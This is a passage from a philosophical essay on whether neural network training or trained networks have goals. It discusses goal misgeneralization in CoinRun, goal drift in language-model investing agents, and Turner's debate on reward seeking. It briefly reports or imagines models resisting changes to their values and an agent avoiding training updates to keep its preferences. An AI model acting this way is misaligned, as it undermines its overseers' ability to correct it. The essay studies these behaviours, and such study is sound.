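Ordinary training meets it too, because the dataset stays the same while the weights change. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a network learns from the results of its own actions. A program assigns each result a numerical reward, and the updates make actions that led to high rewards more likely. A robot learning to reach a door may at first record mostly collisions with the nearest wall, but after some training more of its records will come from the area around the door. The data therefore change as the weights do, and if the data are the field, the field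 is not stable.

We can avoid this problem by treating the room and the reward rule as the field. Together they determine the average reward the robot would earn with any setting of the weights, and the negative of that average can serve as the loss. The robot's latest records then provide an estimate of the loss's slope at the current weights. These records change as the weights move, just as a turtle senses something different in each part of the ocean, but the room and the reward rule stay the same. Field theory requires only the conditions that direct the system to be stable. For example, the plants on Aldabra could change without affecting the rail's loss of flight, as long as no predators arrived.

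This reply doesn't work if the surroundings change as quickly as the weights. Suppose a network learns rock-paper-scissors by playing against a copy of itself, and the copy receives every update. If both favour rock, the network learns to play paper more often. Soon the copy favours paper too, so the network moves on to scissors and then back to rock. The best move keeps changing because the opponent does, even though the rules stay the same. Field theory gives us no reason to expect a steady course here, and the network may keep cycling through the three moves.

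Most other cases lie somewhere between the robot and this game. The users of a video site, for example, may change their habits in response to the network that recommends videos. If their habits change much more slowly than the weights, the users can still be part of a stable field. Otherwise, the case for saying that the weights have a goal is weaker. Whether reinforcement learning meets the condition depends on these relative speeds, so the answer can differ from one use to another.

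### What happens when training stops

When engineers stop training, the weights leave the field and lose this kind of goal-directedness. McShea and Babcock similarly compare two watches. A mechanical watch that runs slow stays behind until somebody resets it, while a watch that receives a signal from a phone corrects itself. Weights in training are like the watch with the signal, and stored weights are like the mechanical one.

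The weights also stop moving, whereas a bacterium that leaves a food gradient keeps swimming and tumbling but no longer heads anywhere in particular. To put the weights in a similar state, we would have to keep the optimizer running and feed it random numbers instead of gradients.

The fact that stored weights would start moving toward low loss again if someone resumed training is not much of a reason to credit them with a goal, because almost any other list of numbers of the right length would do the same, provided that it lay within the basin of attraction. The stored weights also don't determine which loss they would move to reduce. For example, a weight that settled at 3 under the loss (w − 3)² will move to 5 if training resumes with (w − 5)². Without a loss, the weight has no more tendency to return to 3 than to go anywhere else.

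If the network that learned to steer the robot keeps steering it after its weights are fixed, the robot is the entity, the light in the room is part of the field that guides it, and the weights have become part of the mechanism. Babcock and McShea allow for this kind of change, since they say a cell can be a field for the molecules inside it and part of the mechanism of the tissue around it.

As under Flint's definition, the robot doesn't inherit the goal of a low loss from training. Similarly, a baby that shrinks from a spider isn't trying to have descendants, even though Babcock and McShea trace this innate fear partly to the ecology in which our species evolved, where it may have helped people survive and have children.

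## The view that the goal belongs to the trained network

Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so any goal the trained network has must lie in what it does. But a network with fixed weights is a mapping from inputs to outputs. Flint's face-identifying network, for example, keeps no record of the last face and does nothing until the next one arrives. A single pass seems to have no course that a disturbance could interrupt.

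But many networks run repeatedly, with each output affecting the next input. A network may receive a camera image and output a movement, which changes what the camera sees next. A chatbot calculates each word from the text so far, including the words it has already produced. A course of behavior can therefore develop over many passes, even though each pass is a fixed calculation.

A very small controller can show both persistence and plasticity. Suppose a robot runs on a straight track with a door at the 3-metre mark, and its network has learned to move it by 0.2 × (3 − x) metres at each step, where x is its position. The robot's position then takes the same values as the weight in the one-weight network did during training. It approaches 3 from 0, and it returns to 3 if somebody pushes the robot to 10. Unlike in training, the network's 3 and 0.2 stay fixed, and only the robot's position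 changes.

But if somebody moves the door to 5 metres, this robot still goes to 3 metres. While the door was at 3 metres, "it goes to the door" and "it goes to the 3-metre mark" described its behaviour equally well. An experimenter can only tell which description is right by moving the door away from the mark.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with simple video games. In one, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The levels varied, so the network could not succeed by memorizing a list of moves.

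The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still got past the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a network keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

Later work supports their reading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a network trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may come only from the network's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the network jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the internal state of a network trained on CoinRun does not represent the coin at all.

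It is less clear that the network had a destination when it ran to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times the network reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. A network heading for the end of the level should have stopped there or turned back. This one behaved more like a torpedo that keeps to a compass heading than one that homes in on a ship. Such a torpedo resumes its heading after a disturbance but may miss the ship.

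Their maze experiment is better evidence that the network had a destination. They trained a network in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network still went to the corner. Because the layouts differed, it could not have got there by following a fixed heading or a fixed list of turns.

In another game, the network had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so another key was always useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the network went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

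Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test of whether such behavior is goal-directed. It compares two explanations of an observed path, one in which something was pursuing one of a range of possible goals and one in which a fixed rule without a goal produced the path. In simulations on a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading to the goal's former location was goal-directed. The probability was only about 0.07 for a path from a policy that had memorized a single route and moved at random once its start had changed. That policy scores low because it cannot adapt to a new start, so the test is partly one of plasticity. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

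The CoinRun experiment also makes it harder to say which part of a trained system has the goal. The training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The same reward produced two components that responded to different things, and neither responded much to the coin. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor kept going right, as the permeable wall showed.

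Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the network's behaviour in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original finding and also reported that the network can find coins anywhere if the training coins are spread over the rightmost fifth of the level. So if a trained network has a goal, we can't infer it from the reward alone.

### Keeping to an assigned goal

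A language model can also act over many steps, if a program gives it tools and returns the results as text. People call such a system a language-model agent. Its goal usually comes from the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the text.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well four of these agents kept to an assigned goal. Each agent managed an imaginary firm's investments quarter by quarter, with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. The researchers chose the stocks so that serving one goal meant neglecting the other. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the goal it had not been assigned, but none instructed it to change.

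The researchers measured drift by comparing each run under pressure with a run without it. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift would be 0.2. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent to ignore everything else, almost eliminated drift.

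This steadiness is weak evidence of persistence, because an agent could achieve it by repeating its earlier choices. Arike and colleagues therefore ran a harder test. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund met a certain condition and then return to reducing emissions, so an agent that repeated its earlier choices would fail after the switch.

An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some of which included 64 quarters of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. All the agents tended to be worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

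To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long, meaningless message. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. The agents seemed to be copying the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

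Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, came closer to pushing the robot off course. They also changed the measure. Arike and colleagues had added up investments over a whole period, so early mistakes continued to count against an agent that later corrected them. The newer measure depends only on what the agent holds now:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

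An agent with three quarters of its budget in the right stocks and the rest in the wrong ones scores 0.25. If it moves everything into the right stocks, it scores zero, whatever it held before. The measure can therefore show an agent returning to its course, which persistence requires.

The newer models in this experiment showed almost no drift over 30 quarters when the only pressure came from messages. The researchers then gave them the investments and decision record from a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and ten quarters to recover. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. When the inherited record included a 32-quarter phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones.

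The inherited record acts rather like momentum in an optimizer, carrying the direction of earlier steps into new ones. How well a model can resist it depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put a queue of patients in order, most models recovered from a similar takeover. In Flint's terms, the basin of attraction was wider there. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for later ones.

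Even a perfect score would not establish whether the goal belonged to the network or to the prompt. In a further experiment, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run so that it assigned the opposite goal. The GPT models, which had been the best at recovering, adopted the new goal immediately. The weights seem to make these models ready to adopt whatever goal the prompt assigns. Without the prompt, nothing directs the network to reduce emissions, just as nothing moves stored weights toward a particular loss. Arike and colleagues accept this limit and say they did not investigate goals that a model acquires in training.

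### Whether reward becomes the goal

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that a network trained with reward need not seek it, even though reward is the obvious candidate for the network's goal, if training gives it one at all. On his account, a reward only strengthens the calculations that led to the rewarded action. If a network reaches the exit of a maze by turning right, the resulting update makes it more likely to turn right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there. To behave this way, the network has to distinguish exits from walls, but it doesn't have to represent the place in the computer's memory that stores the reward.

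He compares training with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. People are usually more concerned with food or love, as Langosco and colleagues also point out.

Critics replied that training may well select networks that do seek reward. A network that understood its situation well enough could predict which actions would earn reward and choose those. It would do as well as a network that just tried to complete the task, and better wherever completing the task doesn't earn the most reward, for example because the program that assigns the reward contains an error. Gradient descent tends to strengthen whatever earns more reward, so over time it should favour the network that seeks reward. The critics accept that gradient descent doesn't always find the best policy, but they think a policy's higher reward is still a strong reason to expect it over another. One critic also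 questioned the comparison with evolution, because people do seem to have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren.

There are two answers to this. One is that training cannot distinguish a network that seeks reward from one that does the task for some other reason, as long as both choose the same actions, so the reward gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other.

The other answer is that a network in reinforcement learning influences its own training data. Turner imagines an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and then enters a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it never goes to the blueberry, no update will make it seek blueberries. An agent that could foresee such an update might even avoid the blueberry to keep its preference for raspberries. A critic objected that an agent with that much foresight would also foresee the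 reward of 100 and go to the blueberry. He bet that EfficientZero, an existing program that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, would do that, but he did not report an experiment.

The CoinRun result fits Turner's account, because rewarding a network for reaching coins produced one that ran to the right. It doesn't refute the critics, since running to the right earned the full reward throughout training. A fair test would need a network that can predict its own reward and a training environment where acting on those predictions earns more reward than doing the task.

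Even if the critics are right, the network's goal would differ from the goal of training. A network that had learned to seek reward could keep seeking it after training stopped, when reward no longer changed any weight.

### Changing what actions do

The tests so far have each changed a network's situation or the location of its supposed target. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that changes the effects of actions instead. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently.

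In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so 25% of the time it slips to the side it didn't choose. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and a 10% chance of being on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that learns from repeated trials will start choosing left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not adapt if the pipe gets wider.

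A further experiment can identify what the mouse is after. If its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice, so it values its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They proved that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy. They also thought that Flint's definition left open which part of an optimizing system is the agent, a question their own method can help answer.

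Most trained networks fail this test. If we reverse the motor of the robot on the track, its network will still output a movement of +0.6 at position 0, and the robot will go to −0.6, then −1.32, and keep moving away from the door. The robot could correct for a push, but it can't correct for a change in what its own commands do. If we retrain the network with the motor reversed, it will learn to give the opposite commands. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, while the policy it produces generally isn't. They say the same of a thermostat, which won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that.

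This favours the training system over the trained network, but only if the actions are the robot's. If the actions are the updates to the weights, ordinary gradient descent fails too, as the one-weight network did when its minus sign became a plus.

The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. We could give the robot's network a memory and train it to make a small trial movement, then reverse its commands if the robot goes the wrong way. It would then cope with either motor, even with fixed weights. A language model might pass more easily, since we could tell it in a message that the commands for buying and selling had been swapped. The goal-drift experiments didn't test this, because the researchers changed the goals, the messages and the history, but not the effects of the agent's tools.

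Whether the robot with a memory adapts its policy also depends on what we count as the policy. The whole rule that turns the robot's history into movements never changes, but the rule it follows after the trial movement changes whenever we reverse the motor. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables we put in the model, and that the level of detail may affect whether we find an agent. So their criterion doesn't rule out a goal in a network with fixed weights, but it requires the network to do some of its adapting while it runs.

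### Gradient descent in the activations

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues argued that in-context learning works by gradient descent on the examples. The descent would take place in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates from its input.

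Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, and then asks what goes with 4. The rule "multiply by a" fits both examples if a is 3, which makes the answer 12. We can find a by gradient descent, using half the sum of the squared errors as the loss. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.1 × (15 − 5a) to a. Starting from 0, the first three steps change a to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and the answer to 6, 9 and 10.5.

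A transformer's attention layers can do this kind of calculation. An attention layer multiplies each piece of information in the text by a factor that depends on how it relates to the place where the network needs an answer, then adds up the results. In a simplified form of attention, that factor can be the product of the two inputs. For our examples, the sum is 3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4), or 60, and a tenth of this is 6, the same answer that one step of gradient descent gives. Further layers can perform further steps. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that this arrangement is possible, and reported strong evidence that transformers made only of attention layers arrive at it when trained on simple regression tasks, which require fitting a rule to numerical examples.

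If they are right, even a single pass can have a course through the layers. Suppose a researcher stops our example after one layer and overwrites the activations so that they correspond to an estimate of 5 instead of 1.5. The next three layers will bring the estimate to 4, 3.5 and 3.25, provided that the researcher has changed every number that depends on it. The pass would also be plastic, since the estimate approaches 3 from many starting values. However, the corrections end with the last layer, so the network may not recover from a large disturbance.

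*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In our example, the simplest such method would divide the slope by the curvature, which is 5, and go from any estimate to 3 in one step. This objection matters little for the question of goals, because a second-order method also moves toward a low error from different starts and can correct a disturbance at least as well.

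More importantly, the evidence is narrow. According to *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), the evidence comes from transformers trained on random linear regression problems, and it is hard even to define what learning gradient descent would mean for functions in general. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea to classification, but its full title says only that transformers "may" learn this way. None of this shows that a large language model runs gradient descent when it answers an ordinary question.

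Even if a network ran an optimization process in its activations, that process would not have to be the source of the network's behaviour in the world. Its target would be a good fit to the examples in the prompt, rather than reaching a door or a corner. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network runs an optimization process of its own. The controller on the track shows that a system can pursue a goal without running such a process, since it returns to the 3-metre mark using a single multiplication.

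### How to tell whether a network has a goal of its own

A low training loss does not settle this for any particular network, because networks with equal loss can behave differently. A better experiment would fix the weights, start the network in many situations, disturb it along the way, and record where it ends up. Lee and McShea's scores could then measure how reliably it gets there. The experimenter would also have to separate outcomes that coincided in training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, the wall and the right-hand direction, until one description predicted the behaviour better than the others.

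For a language model, the instructions need to vary too. If the outcome changes whenever the prompt does, the prompt assigned the goal. If the model keeps steering toward the same outcome under different prompts, or without any instruction, the goal is more plausibly its own. Arike and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being instructed to.

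Asking the model about its goal is less useful. In the same study, the goals agents stated at the end of a run agreed well with their drift scores, and GPT-4o mini stated a misaligned goal in most runs. But an agent that has just read a long record of its own purchases can describe the pattern in them whether or not it has a goal.

Evidence from inside the network would help more. Suppose researchers find activations that seem to represent the door's location and change them to represent another location. If the robot then goes to the new location from wherever it starts, and corrects its course when somebody pushes it, the network is using that representation to steer. The track controller has something simpler, a fixed 3. Anyone who thinks persistence and plasticity are sufficient can still say the controller has a goal, but someone who prefers Kenton and colleagues' criterion will want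 to reverse the motor before deciding.

In all these tests we observe the robot, so a defender of Flint's view could say that the goal belongs to the robot and the room together. Swapping the parts would help to decide whether it does. If the same weights take a second robot to the door of a different room, and different weights take the first robot somewhere else, the network determines where the robots go.

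## The view that persistence is not enough for having a goal

If you release a marble at the lip of a bowl, it eventually comes to rest at the bottom. It gets there from any point on the lip, and it rolls back if you push it away. The marble is therefore plastic and persistent, but few people would say it has a goal.

Training faces the same doubt, because gradient descent works much like a ball rolling downhill through thick syrup. The syrup keeps the ball from coasting, so its speed at any point depends only on the slope there. Plain gradient descent with a small step size moves the weights in nearly the same way. Anyone who says that training has a goal must either say the same of the ball or explain what the ball lacks.

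Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem, since it arises for almost anything that settles into a steady state. He considers three responses: accepting all such systems as goal-directed, making goals depend on the people who take an interest in a system, and adding a condition that marbles and pendulums fail. Nagel added a condition because he thought that without one, nearly every process would count as goal-directed and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

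### Nagel's condition

Nagel required the variables that control a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning, within limits, that the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, lists this requirement alongside persistence and plasticity and calls all three reasonable.

Nagel's example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. In a passage that Bedau quotes, Nagel pointed out that if the governor isn't connected to the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The two depend on each other only because of how the machine is built. With a pendulum, by contrast, the laws of nature alone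 determine how strongly gravity pulls the bob back from a given position.

Plain gradient descent at first looks like the pendulum, because the weights and the data determine each correction, much as the marble's position determines the pull on it. In the one-weight network with the loss (w − 3)² and a step size of 0.1, for example, a weight of 4 always receives a correction of −0.2.

But if we disconnect the optimizer, as Nagel disconnected the governor, training looks more like the steam engine. The gradient at 4 is still 2, as a matter of arithmetic, but the weight no longer has to move in any particular direction. A line of the program connects the gradient to the change in the weight, just as a linkage connects the governor's arms to the valve.

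The result depends on which variables have to be independent, and Nagel left this unclear. Bedau tested six versions of the condition and found a fault in each. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each version to plain gradient descent.

| Version of the condition | Bedau's objection | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with temperature passes | Passes, with the weights and the data |
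| At least two independent forces restore it | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes | Passes, if each training example counts as a force |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood fail | Fails, because the examples' effects simply add up |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing forces | Most real goal-directed systems fail, because they have to match the disturbance | Fails |
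| The same, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | The marble passes, because the balance disappears if somebody shatters the bowl | Passes |
| The link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | An absurdly elaborate pendulum passes | Fails with one weight, may pass with billions |

Nagel adopted the fifth version in reply to a critic. Training passes it, but the marble does too, so passing it doesn't show that training has a goal.

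McShea objects more generally that there is no principled way to separate processes that merely follow natural laws from those that depend on an independent mechanism. A governor and the factory that made it follow the laws of nature as strictly as a marble does. The distinction is even harder to draw in computers. A program that simulates a marble in a bowl contains a line for gravity, which a programmer could delete. It would be strange to conclude that the simulated marble has a goal and the real one doesn't, just because the simulated gravity can be removed.

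Nagel's remark about physics before Newton suggests a different standard, where whether a system counts as goal-directed depends on what people know about it. By that standard, training would not be goal-directed for the engineers who wrote the update rule, but it might be for someone who saw only the loss falling.

Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, follows McShea in thinking that denying a system has a goal because it is predictable confuses having a goal with being mysterious. He imagines that biologists discover a law that predicts almost perfectly how microbes move toward food. The microbes would seem more mechanical, but they would behave exactly as before, so he sees no reason to conclude that they were never goal-directed. If he is right, being able to write the update rule on one line does not count against training being goal-directed.

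### Momentum, Adam and clipping

Real optimizers are more complicated than plain gradient descent, and some have parts that look independent in Nagel's sense. With momentum, as the square-root program showed, the next correction no longer depends only on the current weight. In the one-weight network, if a run starts at 0 and keeps nine tenths of the total from earlier steps, the weight moves to 0.6, 1.62, 2.81 and 3.93. The slope at 3.93 points back toward 3, but the retained total carries the weight on to 4.74.

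The weight and the optimizer's total can therefore vary independently, but so can the position and speed of a marble, which also rolls past the bottom and up the other side. Engineers call one form of gradient descent with momentum the heavy-ball method. If this independence were enough for having a goal, the marble would have one too.

Adam is more like a governor. Suppose we multiply the loss in the one-weight network by 11. The lowest point is still at 3, but every gradient is 11 times larger, so plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 now diverges, as it did before with a step size of 1.1. Adam divides one running average by the square root of the other, which cancels the factor of 11, so its steps stay about the same size. If we make this change in the middle of a run, Adam's steps are larger until the averages catch up.

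Adam thus has a part that registers the size of the gradients, and the program uses it to compensate. This keeps the size of the steps steady, but the goal in question was a low loss. If this mechanism gives anything a goal, it gives the optimizer the goal of a steady step size.

Gradient clipping is a rule that many engineers add to stop a run from diverging. If the gradient is larger than some limit, the program shrinks it to that limit. The square-root program diverged from 4 with a step size of 0.05. Limiting the gradient to 10 keeps each step to at most 0.5, so the estimate goes from 4 to 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1.425 and 1.416. The program now reaches a root from every start except 0.

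Yet clipping adds no independent variable. The current estimate alone determines the next one, and with a single weight, clipping has the same effect as replacing the steep upper sides of the bowl with gentler, straight ones. Clipping makes the program far better at recovering, while momentum, which does add an independent variable, made the weight overshoot. So Nagel's condition doesn't pick out the optimizers that recover best.

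### Benefit and self-maintenance

Bedau concluded that making a pendulum more complicated will never give it a goal. He thought that a goal also requires value, and the behaviour of marbles and pendulums need not be good for anything that has interests of its own. He imagined an animal whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble rolls as it would in any other bowl, but it is part of a goal-directed system that includes the animal or the people.

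A training run is like the marble that people use as an instrument. A low loss is useful to the engineers, but it doesn't benefit the weights or the computer. Bedau makes the same point about a whirlpool in a draining bath, which needs a constant flow of water but doesn't benefit from it. On his account, the goal of training belongs to a larger system that includes people. One difficulty for this account is a weapon that Rosenblueth and Wiener described, which turned on innocent victims. It may have benefited nobody, but it still homed in on them.

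The philosophers Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich proposed in 2017 that goals belong to systems that maintain themselves. The parts of an organism keep one another going. The heart, for example, pumps blood to the muscles that draw in air, and it needs the oxygen from that air. Such a system also has to produce the structures that control its own maintenance, as an organism does when it grows and repairs its organs. The marble has no goal on this view, because rolling to the bottom does nothing to maintain the bowl. A candle flame comes closer, since it melts the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't meet the second requirement because it doesn't make its own wick.

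A training system does less than a flame to keep itself going. A low loss doesn't keep the computer powered or the data in storage, and a high loss doesn't damage either. The program rewrites the weights at every step, but it doesn't produce the optimizer, the loss function or the data. Engineers tend to stop runs that are going badly, so success may help a run continue for a while, but they also stop runs that have succeeded.

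On this view, the trained network comes little closer to having a goal, because its weights remain in storage whatever the robot it controls does. If the robot returned to a charger whenever its battery ran low, this behaviour would help to sustain itself, but the robot still couldn't repair its own motors.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama also ground goals in self-maintenance, but they include maintaining a system's organized patterns of sensing and moving. They hold that genuine teleological behaviour requires, among other things, that a system start an action in relation to a goal and adjust the action to compensate for disturbances. A network that steers a robot to a door has nothing to maintain, even if it seems to do both, because its fixed weights preserve its patterns of movement whether or not it uses them.

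A network that is still learning by reinforcement might have something to maintain, because its actions affect its later training data and so its later behaviour. Turner's imagined agent, which avoided a blueberry to keep its preference for raspberries, would be preserving part of its own organization. If a real network did this during training, the organizational account would give us a reason to attribute that goal to the network. The goal is unlikely to belong to the training system, since the network would be avoiding an update that training would otherwise make.

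### Systems that can make mistakes

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that goal-directed actions can go wrong. Blood can clot too late to stop a wound from bleeding, or clot when there is no wound and block an artery. They propose that goal-directed actions are those we can assess as reliable, accurate, timely and effective, or as mistaken. An action can meet this criterion without an intention or a belief behind it.

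They explain mistakes using what they call markers, physical signs that stand in for something that matters. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptor for injury. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that touches the blood when a vessel is damaged. This usually works, but it can also start a clot when the body doesn't need one.

Random batches give training something like a marker, because the slope of the loss on a small sample stands in for its slope on the whole dataset. An unrepresentative sample can move the weights in a direction that increases the loss on the whole dataset. A marble can't be misdirected this way, because it responds to the slope itself. Someone who argues that training is goal-directed can therefore point to a real difference between the marble and ordinary training, but not between the marble and gradient descent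 with exact gradients.

An uphill step is less clearly a mistake in the sense Hill and colleagues intend. They assess actions by how well a living thing does in its environment, and clotting at the wrong time can kill the animal. A step that raises the loss harms nothing in the computer. We call it a mistake because the engineers want a low loss, or because we have already assumed a low loss is the goal.

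The engineers' standard may be good performance on new examples rather than a low training loss, since they usually want a network that does well on new examples. The training loss is only an indicator of this. A run can keep lowering the training loss by memorizing examples while performance on new ones gets worse. By the engineers' standard, the run has then gone wrong, even though it has come closer to the target that training is supposed to have.

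The trained network raises the same question. While the coin was always at the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, moving right reliably reached it, so the level's layout served as a marker for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the network kept moving right, much as blood can clot without a wound. This was a mistake if the network's goal was to get the coin, but not if its goal was to go right.

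Okasha discusses a similar gap between goals and functions in plankton, which move up and down in the water each day as the light changes. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light level constant, as experiments with artificial light can show. Okasha thinks the behaviour's evolutionary function is probably something correlated with the light level, such as avoiding predators. Similarly, moving right could be the network's goal even if training selected that behaviour because it led to coins. We could then judge the network by whether it reaches the coin, but reaching the coin would not be its goal.

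### Goals that depend on the describer

The search for a better condition may be misguided if whether a system has a goal depends partly on how people describe it. In the simplest version of this view, a persistent and plastic system has a goal if people care about the state it tends toward. Bedau objects that organisms nobody has discovered would then have no goals, and that caring where a marble ends up doesn't give the marble a goal. A training run would also lose its goal if the engineers forgot about it overnight, even though nothing in the computer had changed.

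Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) defend a more careful version in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They start from a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed toward an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it is optimizing for that outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a score of this kind shows only how well a formal model fits the system and is not an objective measure of goal-directedness.

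In one thought experiment, a mouse will end up in a black hole whichever way it moves. Every move is equally good for reaching the black hole, so wandering at random is optimal. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing black holes depends on how we set up the model. A stone that can't move raises a similar problem, since doing nothing is the best it can do to get cheese.

Weights on a disk are like the stone. MacDermott and colleagues proved that, on their definition, a system can't be goal-directed toward an outcome it can't affect. This is the right result for stored weights. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that in a similar case, where there is no cheese for the mouse to find, the mouse's score of zero is also the highest possible score, so it doesn't distinguish one way of behaving from another.

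A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs toward some cheese may be seeking that piece, any cheese, or any food. Similarly, a training run may be moving toward a low loss on its data, a low loss on data of that kind, or a particular behavior that happens to give a low loss. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we can always think of a finer description.

But experiments can still rule out some descriptions. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the description "it goes to the coin" predicted the network's behaviour badly. An observer chooses which models to compare, but the system's behaviour determines which fits best. Rajcic and Søgaard also show that the calculations become intractable once several agents respond to one another. This limits measurement, and they grant that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

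Their view makes it less important which system has the goal. One model might describe the whole computer as optimizing, another the weights under a fixed loss, and a third the robot that the trained network steers. If goal-directedness is only a matter of how well a model fits, all three can fit well, and we don't have to choose which one really has it.

Okasha asks whether statements about goals in biology are objectively true, an anthropomorphic bias or a useful heuristic. He asks this separately for different kinds of statement. Some are about processes that tend toward an endpoint, as when a bacterium moves to where there is more oxygen. Others are about animals that act on a mental representation of their goal. Biologists also describe evolved behaviour as if it were a rational choice. They may say, for instance, that female rats kill malformed offspring because they know the offspring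 won't survive.

Keeping these claims apart helps when we discuss neural networks. Like the statement about the bacterium, "Training tends toward a low loss" can be literally true even if nothing represents the loss as a goal. "The network wants reward" could be a claim about a representation, which researchers would have to look for inside the network. It could also be a heuristic, like the remark about the rats, and then we should judge it by how well it predicts what the network does. The bias is to move from one kind of claim to another without new evidence, for example by treating a run's recovery from damage as a sign that the run wants a low loss.

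Okasha also notes that Nagel assumed he knew which systems were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and used those judgements to test his definition. This assumption is even less safe for training, because people already disagree about whether training is goal-directed. Most of us are confident that the marble has no goal, but we can't infer from that how similar to a marble a system can be and still have one.

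### Degrees of goal-directedness

The remaining response is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, as Babcock does, though he says it is only barely so. Gravity and the curve of the bowl guide it to the bottom, and it can stray for a few seconds at most. His rule of thumb is that the more something can depart from its course and still return, the more goal-directed it is. A falling rock can hardly stray at all, so it ranks below the marble, and a torpedo ranks above both.

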